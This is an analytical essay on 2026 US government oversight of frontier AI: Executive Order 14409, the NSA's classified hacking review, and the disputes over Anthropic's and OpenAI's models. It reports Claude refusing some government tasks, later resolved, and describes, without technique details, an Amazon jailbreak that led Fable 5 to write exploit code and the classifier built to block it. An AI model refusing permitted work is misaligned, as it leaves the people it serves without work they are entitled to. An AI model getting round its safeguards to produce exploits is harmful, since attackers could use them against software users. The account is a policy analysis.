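Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, put a civilian body, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, in charge of most testing. The institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, became the companies' main contact in government and led voluntary, unclassified tests of models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting on their own, as well as discrimination and threats to free expression where appropriate. The Energy Department led on nuclear risks. The NSA's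 AI Security Center had the narrower job of developing, within 120 days, rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up cyberattacks.

Biden also required any agency that tested a model to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would normally tell the developer. The NSA could therefore test in secret, but the institute, a civilian body, was supposed to see every agency's results and deal with the companies.

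This arrangement was only partly open. The institute reported its findings each year to the president, not the public, and the memorandum had a classified annex, but anyone could read which agency tested for which danger.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up a review that covers only hacking. It gave three bodies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect government and business networks. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model.

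The clause on the NSA director's power is ambiguous. Under it, the agencies have to find the threshold at which a model should count as covered, and the NSA director makes "such a determination". This could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model passes it, or both. Defense One takes it to mean decisions about individual models. The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA and other defence officials, but does not have to follow their advice. The Commerce Department, which is not on that list, advises on the design of the process but has no stated part in deciding which models are covered. The order does not mention CAISI.

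The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early, for example to repair their own systems. The order sets no limit on how long they may have it before everyone else, so if the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for 60, the public would wait 90 days. News reports often omitted this partner stage and described the period as 30 days before release. The order also does not specify what happens if the officials have not finished by day 30.

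Developers and the government are to choose the early-access partners together. The stated aims are "secure innovation" and stronger protection for critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for who qualifies. A bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals have a similar tool, and it can learn to use the model before other banks do. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August and called the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability. She thinks the list of partners could be the most important part of the process.

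The order's bar on mandatory licensing only prevents officials from citing that section as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. They can still use other laws, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have. Another clause prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order. The Commerce Department did not breach the order when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls that action a departure from the administration's stated approach.

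The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The NSA helps set it up, but the order doesn't require the agency to hand over flaws it discovers while examining a covered model. Two days after Trump signed the order, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that the government should disclose flaws rather than keep them secret. Guariglia (2026) argued in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* that as AI makes flaws easier to find, other people will more often find the same ones, so keeping a flaw secret is less valuable than it used to be. This is a good argument, but it's weaker for a flaw that only an unreleased model can find, because the NSA would have a head start until competitors caught up.

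### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the whole leaked draft.

The draft and the signed order are nearly identical. The main difference is that the draft offered the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order offers up to 30. Some companies had wanted about 14 days, according to two unnamed sources in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). Both versions use identical wording to give the NSA director the power to decide and to bar mandatory licensing.

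The reasons for the delay are less clear. Trump told reporters that the order might have been a "blocker" when the United States was leading China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, each spoke to Trump shortly before the signing was cancelled. Politico's explanation was that the top chief executives could not attend. But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to sign, and he signed a revised order twelve days later without a ceremony. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

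The second version cut the government's time with each model by two-thirds but left the NSA's authority intact. This looks like a compromise that gave companies what mattered most to them, since every week of delay costs a developer money. But the drafts don't show who wrote the NSA clause or whether anyone tried to remove it. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, an anonymous former official gave an explanation unrelated to rivalry over authority. The official said that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests and explained what their models could do, but that officials now felt able to test models themselves.

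### The June memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum to the security agencies, which the White House published. One sentence in it cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had made the civilian institute the companies' main contact and required other agencies to share their results with it. Neither of Trump's June documents replaces the duty to share results. The classified annex, due by early September, might do so, but outsiders can't check. The Commerce Secretary was among the addressees of Biden's memorandum but not of Trump's, which does not mention the Commerce Department.

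Trump gave the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security. White House officials would then review the methods before publication, "where appropriate". The methods cover only systems that the security agencies use, but a company that wants to sell to those agencies will have to satisfy the NSA's methods, and may well build its models with them in mind.

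The memorandum also calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and for faster purchasing to close the gap between what the public can use and what those staff can. The NSA therefore helps decide which models the government should see early and also stands to be among the first to use them. The Decoder, citing Politico's unnamed sources, describes a task force that General Rudd set up to put commercial models on top-secret networks. Most of its technical expertise comes from the AI Security Center, the office that Biden had told to test models for danger. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief, who expects AI to make work that now takes days or weeks "much faster".

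The NSA may get any model that the director designates as covered a month before most other users, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But the agency also depends on companies' goodwill, which is a reason not to annoy them with needless reviews. The documents create both incentives but can't show which is stronger.

### A framework that officials would not publish

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, the deadline in the order. Three days later, officials told a handful of companies in a briefing that the text would stay private, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Semafor. The officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why the text would stay private.

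Critics objected to the choice of companies as much as to the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller developers and those that release open-weight models. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework's text, which was still private on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models.

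It was also hard to find out whether anyone was using the framework. When the NSA's Tim Kosiba asked for access to "all the models" in August, he did not name any company or confirm that any had submitted an unreleased model. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its new Astra model and had found the process "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. A company can therefore disclose only the reviews that went well.

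Defense One also reported in August that the White House had told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. This exception is odd if the programme is meant to prevent harm, because a check before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. There may be practical reasons for the exception. Chinese developers are unlikely to send their unreleased models to the NSA, and American open-weight models might not be good enough at hacking to qualify.

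The exception for open-weight models does not fit the institutional-interest explanation very well either. An agency that wanted the widest possible authority would have kept them in the programme. Still, the NSA loses only early access, because it can download such a model on the day of release. Political direction seems the better explanation, since Trump wanted to avoid burdening the industry. According to unnamed Politico sources cited by Semafor, the review would apply only to US developers' top products.

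### Reports of rejected models

The most serious claim about the review has the least support. VandeHei wrote in December that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but did not identify the models, their developers or the officials who decided, and cited no source, even an anonymous one. VandeHei had spent the week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco and is unlikely to have invented the claim, but "rejected or pulled back" could describe very different events.

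"Pulled back" might include the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted in June, whose cases were already public. If so, there are fewer hidden cases than the sentence suggests. "Rejected" is a strange word for a voluntary scheme, because the order gives nobody the power to reject a model. It might mean that an official asked a company to wait and the company agreed, or that an official threatened to use export controls, in which case the scheme would not really be voluntary.

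The official texts show who has formal authority, what changed between versions, and which departments lost a role, but not how often the NSA director has used the power, how close any model came to the threshold, or what officials said to companies on the phone. A list of the models reviewed, with the dates when each reached the government, the partners and the public, would answer most of these questions without revealing how the tests work.

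### Who should test the models

CAISI already had experience evaluating models when it began to lose influence. In early May 2026, it announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff could see what the models could do, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. CAISI's announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

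By then, agencies were arguing over who would control the testing. According to Görgen, the Washington Post reported that the intelligence agencies were on one side and the Commerce Department on the other. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) still found an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

The NSA stood to gain an early look at tools it could use for attack and defence, and a say in who else received them. CAISI had more to lose, because its influence depends on companies' cooperation and on the findings it publishes. If the NSA took over the testing, CAISI would have little reason to exist. Some of CAISI's supporters also have interests of their own. The Commerce Department's job is to promote American business, and a company may reasonably prefer a tester that does not also run hacking operations.

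Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models. That is a fair argument for access, but it doesn't justify giving the agencies control of the evaluation. Under Biden's memorandum, the NSA was to run classified hacking tests while a civilian institute dealt with the companies and collected the results. Supporters of the new arrangement would need to show that this division of work had failed. The former official's complaint about hand-holding is some evidence that early testing was weak, but testing seems to have been weak at every agency.

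Görgen's main objection concerns accountability. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had compared the planned review to that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA must seek public comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Görgen slightly overstates the contrast by calling the intelligence agencies' proceedings exempt from freedom of information requests. The law applies to the NSA, but it exempts classified records, and a 1959 statute lets the agency withhold information about its activities. In practice, anyone asking why a model was late would face much the same obstacle as under a full exemption.

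The move from Commerce to the NSA fits the institutional-interest explanation. The order's narrow scope is also close to what Halperin's theory predicts, since the NSA took on hacking risks but apparently not the other dangers. But Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials that spring because it was so good at hacking, and the government's best hackers work at the NSA, so a president worried only about the threat could have made the same choice. Ending the duty to share results with CAISI is harder to justify by the threat, because passing results to another government office with cleared staff would not help an attacker.

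Some of this may be improvised. *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht's essay on the government's growing control of AI, attributes the shift of power towards intelligence agencies to "mad executive scrambles" rather than a plan. Leicht thinks officials often reverse part of what they have done, but some of it usually remains. The sudden cut from 90 days of access to 30, the ceremony cancelled while executives were in flight and the vanished announcement all fit this description.

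### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and the order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official language. At the event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

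Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. This inference is plausible. The appointment puts the same official in charge of coordinating AI policy and of the agencies that estimate the foreign threat. If those estimates are too high, fewer of the people making AI policy will have a reason to question them.

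The task force's first known demands look more like financial regulation, Clayton's former field. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An intelligence chief who wanted to keep all scrutiny of AI inside the secret agencies would be unlikely to start by bringing in private auditors. But auditors who check a company's procedures don't replace the NSA's tests of what a model can do, so the agency gives up nothing by accepting them.

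### Publishing the threshold but not the test

The government has good reasons to keep secret the tasks in a hacking benchmark, such as breaking into a practice network or finding a flaw in a program. If it published them, developers could train their models on them, and scores would no longer mean much. Attackers could also see which methods worry officials most. Some tasks might rely on unpatched flaws or on techniques the NSA uses against foreign governments, so publishing them would damage both American defences and spying.

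Critics mostly object to other kinds of secrecy. Developers can't plan for a review without knowing what makes a model covered, or contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Semafor that the Trump team was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Companies that attended the briefing also have an advantage, because they can schedule training and releases around rules their competitors have never seen. De Mooy suggests that companies might advertise a completed review. If customers came to expect one, a start-up that had never seen the rules would lose sales to companies that had. Guariglia adds that government secrecy and commercial confidentiality together can keep even Congress from learning what it needs to know.

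De Mooy accepts that the government may review models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. De Mooy proposes copying export controls, whose published rules specified encryption key lengths and computer hardware performance while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. Officials would publish the criteria for which models are covered and keep the test itself classified.

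As a hypothetical example, the published rule might cover any model that can take over a well-defended company network, without human help, in more than half of its attempts. Developers would know roughly what to expect, and the networks used in the test would stay secret. The rule would show foreign governments what level of capability concerns the US government. But the government accepted a similar disclosure in the 1990s with its 40-bit limit on exported encryption, since many people assumed that the NSA could break anything it allowed abroad.

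The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a model's hacking ability, unlike the length of a key, can't be read from its specifications. A developer would still have to run its own test or wait for the government's. To address this, De Mooy proposes adding a simple public measure as a first screen, such as the amount of computation used in training, which a company knows in advance. Earlier US rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union sets it at 10²⁵.

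Such a screen would miss some models. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the old US figure, then uses another 1% to train it to hack. The total is 5.05 × 10²⁵, still far below the line, but the model may now be much more dangerous. De Mooy acknowledges this and would add tests of what models can do and checks for important changes after training. Companies might also aim to stay just under a published line, as software makers did when they sold 40-bit products abroad. But the companies at the briefing may already know enough to do that, in which case secrecy would stop only their competitors.

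De Mooy's other proposals would reveal nothing about the test. They include a maximum length for each review, release by default when the time runs out, written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. Only the figures are difficult, because Guariglia counts five US companies at the frontier. A report that officials had restricted one model would soon lead people to its developer, and might tell foreign spies which company to target. Publishing the figures several months late would remove most of that risk. The benchmark is already classified, and the remaining secrecy mainly benefits officials who want to change the rules unnoticed and companies that have already read the rules.

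## The 2026 disputes over access to Anthropic and OpenAI models

The biggest restrictions on AI models in 2026 came from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House, not from the NSA's review. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic three months before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit a release that same month. These disputes produced court rulings, official letters and testimony to Congress, so outsiders can see who made each decision and what reason they gave.

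| When | Decision | Who decided | Stated reason | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 3 March | Blacklist Anthropic | President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary | The military could not trust the company | OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal |
| 7 April | Limit Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations | Anthropic | The model was too good at hacking | Those organisations, including the NSA |
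| Spring | Refuse access for about 70 more companies | White House | Security and limited computing power | Organisations that already had the model |
| 12 June | Require a licence before foreigners could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary | The risk of the models spreading | The Commerce Department, which showed that it could stop a release |
| June | Ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | White House | The model's advanced capabilities | Partners that the government approved |
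| 26 June | Let approved organisations use Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Adequate safeguards | Those organisations |
| 30 June | Lift the controls | Lutnick | Anthropic's security commitments | Anthropic, its customers and government testers |

### The Pentagon blacklists a supplier

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets military contractors, cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after an 18-month review. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and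 lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody at the Pentagon treated those limits as a security risk.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for new terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

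Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This would apparently have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

The written justification came three days later, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and warned that it might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. It emerged in court that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government dropped the part of its case based on that warning. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal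 designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

Lin struck the designation down in August as unlawful punishment for criticising the government. She thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The threats don't quite conflict, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Michael's email is harder to explain, because an official who believed a company might sabotage weapons would probably not hurry to sign a contract with it.

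The Pentagon's intelligence side seems to have had little to do with the designation. Department rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation, but the officials who recommended this one relied on an analysis from the chief information officer.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, which Congress wrote in 2010 with foreign sabotage in mind, covers the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a military system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar risks from "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, without requiring any bad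 intent.

The Pentagon had a stronger case in this court. Anthropic trains Claude, so it can build in refusals, and a model that refuses an order during a battle is a problem even if nobody at the company intervened at the time. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for the government, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. In one case the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version built for national security work.

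The two courts read the same record and disagreed about motive. Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The appeals court found that the statements played no part and that Hegseth acted because the company had refused a contract term. That refusal is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a poor one of why Hegseth tried to stop every military supplier from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

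Michael has since given a reason closer to the appeals court's. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the court record. He objected to limits on how the product may be used and did not mention sabotage.

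OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. In July it said that its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had called intolerable from Anthropic, which makes the designation look even odder. But the exact wording may matter, and OpenAI was describing its own contracts. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

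In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former senior security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 law, but the designation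 under the 2018 law remains in force.

### The NSA uses Mythos anyway

On 7 April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their software. No agency had ordered the company to hold the model back. Anthropic said the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for a wider release, and the NSA's later use of the model tends to support that claim. A small release may also have been convenient for Anthropic, which some officials believed had less computing power than its competitors.

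Two sources told Axios that month that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one said the agency was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. In May, Michael said Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and that the whole government was handling it together.

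The Pentagon can answer the charge of hypocrisy only in part. Hegseth had allowed six months to phase out Anthropic's products, so the NSA did not have to stop using Claude at once, and an agency can reasonably study a tool that it would not trust in battle. But Mythos Preview came out after the designation, so using it was hardly part of a phase-out, and the Pentagon's instructions covered "all DoW systems and networks". The NSA was soon using the model to look for weaknesses in American military networks, even though the designation treated Anthropic as a possible saboteur.

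The White House was meanwhile negotiating for wider government use of Anthropic's Mythos. Even officials who disliked Anthropic admitted its tools could help national security, or damage it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Officials seem to have wanted the product enough to pursue it despite the blacklist.

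Axios also reported that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not have access to Mythos in April, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model. If defense were the only concern, CISA should have been one of the first to get access. The NSA may simply have moved faster because the administration had spent a year shrinking CISA, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA caused the delay.

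When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to the model, the White House refused. It cited security and Anthropic's limited computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The government also used the model, so if Anthropic was short of computing power, each new company could have made the model slower for the agencies that already had it. Project Glasswing later grew to roughly 150 organisations, after weeks of work with the government and other partners.

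### The export directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer such safeguards and was released only to selected Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the letter covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login. That evening it switched both models off for everyone, including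 Americans, and explained why in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The US government's use of export controls against a particular frontier model had no known precedent, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from everywhere. The letter also did not explain how the models would aid anyone's military intelligence.

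It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model online counts as exporting it, since the user gets answers but never receives the weights. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department's best reply would probably be that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But it has also said that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. The company Legion Legaltech raised these objections in a lawsuit on 23 June.

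### What Amazon found

The letter did not describe the danger. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government thought the technique gave users the abilities of Mythos.

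Anthropic disagreed and tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, officials cut off foreigners' access to an American model over a capability that a Chinese model already had.

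Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. A successful jailbreak is also worrying because it shows that the safeguards can fail, and the next failure might expose something worse. Anthropic itself says perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Its best counter-argument is that this is true of all its competitors too, so the same standard would halt nearly every new model.

The directive did not fit the reported danger well. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, which selected partners were supposed to use for this kind of work. The most likely reason for restricting only foreigners is that export law was the quickest tool available, and it applies only to them. Officials may have expected that Anthropic would have to shut the models down completely, but no published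 document shows this.

### The critics' letter and the government's defence

Within two days, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) reports their argument that the restrictions could help America's adversaries more than hurt them. Defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers had others they could use. Many of the signatories presumably worked for companies that wanted the model back, but their argument is sound if other models can do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do.

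The administration said that Amazon had raised a serious concern and that Anthropic had failed to respond to it seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, defended the directive before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congresswoman asked him about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the story. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He added that CAISI, the department's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models.

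CAISI's view is therefore important, but the public knows it only through Anthropic. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, its evaluation would be a strange basis for the directive. But CAISI may have reached this view later, or may have had reservations that Anthropic left out.

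Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments are involved in ordinary export licences but not in this kind of letter, so Lutnick did not need the Pentagon's formal agreement to restrict a model that the military was using.

### The NSA loses a tool

Some NSA analysts were among the users who lost access to Mythos 5. They learned on a Friday in June that their access was ending, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A US official told the defence editor of The Economist that the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had also lost access. They had received the model through Project Glasswing and had no separate right to it. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still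 have earlier versions.

The same official said that Senator Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director when he claimed that Mythos broke into classified systems. The model had been part of an authorised red-team exercise. This makes the claim less alarming, but it also means the NSA lost a tool it was using to protect US secrets.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The restored access covered organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger of the model reaching the wrong people, and that the safeguards were now adequate. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

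Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to search its models for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic says it also promised designated agencies earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and its reports on malicious users before publication. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

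Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

The controls had lasted 18 days, and the way they ended doesn't fit either version of the threat very well. A worldwide restriction on two models was far too broad a response to one jailbreak, and if the danger was that a model this capable could be jailbroken at all, it still existed on 30 June. The biggest change was in Anthropic's relationship with the government. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government would get the next company to cooperate, he answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The review under Trump's order is voluntary, but a developer who heard that answer would think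 carefully before declining it.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

The White House treated OpenAI more gently and did not use export controls. In June it cited GPT-5.6's advanced capabilities and asked the company to release the model only to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied for the time being but objected publicly, saying it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

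The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were not acting in June only to punish Anthropic, since they also restricted a company on good terms with the Pentagon. Both companies had strong models arrive that month, and the government tried to slow both. However, officials made a request to OpenAI before its release, whereas they issued a legal order to Anthropic after its model was out. The timing may explain the difference, because a company can easily delay a model that nobody is using yet.

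The episode also gives little support to the theory that AI companies wanted these limits for themselves. Both developers opposed the limits and lost sales while they lasted. Amazon makes its own models, but it also has a large investment in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the shutdown cost it money too. It has since worked with Anthropic on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

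### What the agencies wanted as customers

The Pentagon contract was small by either side's standards. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by November the stock market valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion. The threat to the company came from the wider ban, which Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

The Pentagon mainly wanted freedom to use what it bought. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and he told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This fits Halperin's observation that organisations often care more about independence than about money. A defence secretary acting in good faith might want the same freedom, since commanders can't easily stop to ask a software company for permission. But a customer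 who objects to a supplier's terms can refuse to buy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Budget figures are less informative about the NSA, because its budget is secret and the government publishes only totals for intelligence as a whole. Even a public budget would not show work that companies do for free, and Anthropic told the California court that some of its work with Mythos on securing critical software came at no cost to national security customers.

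The export bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and Kessler was defending that budget when he answered the questions about Anthropic. An agency seeking more money benefits from looking active, particularly as the bureau had not added a name to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. But the request covers enforcement in general, and nothing published connects it with Lutnick's letter.

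### Who was in charge

These events are hard to reconcile with the idea that security agencies were running AI policy for their own benefit. The Pentagon's civilian leaders blacklisted a company that the department's vetting agency had cleared. A civilian department then took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA, apparently without needing the NSA's permission. The NSA may have gained in the end, since Anthropic promised earlier access to designated government partners, but there is no sign that it planned any of this.

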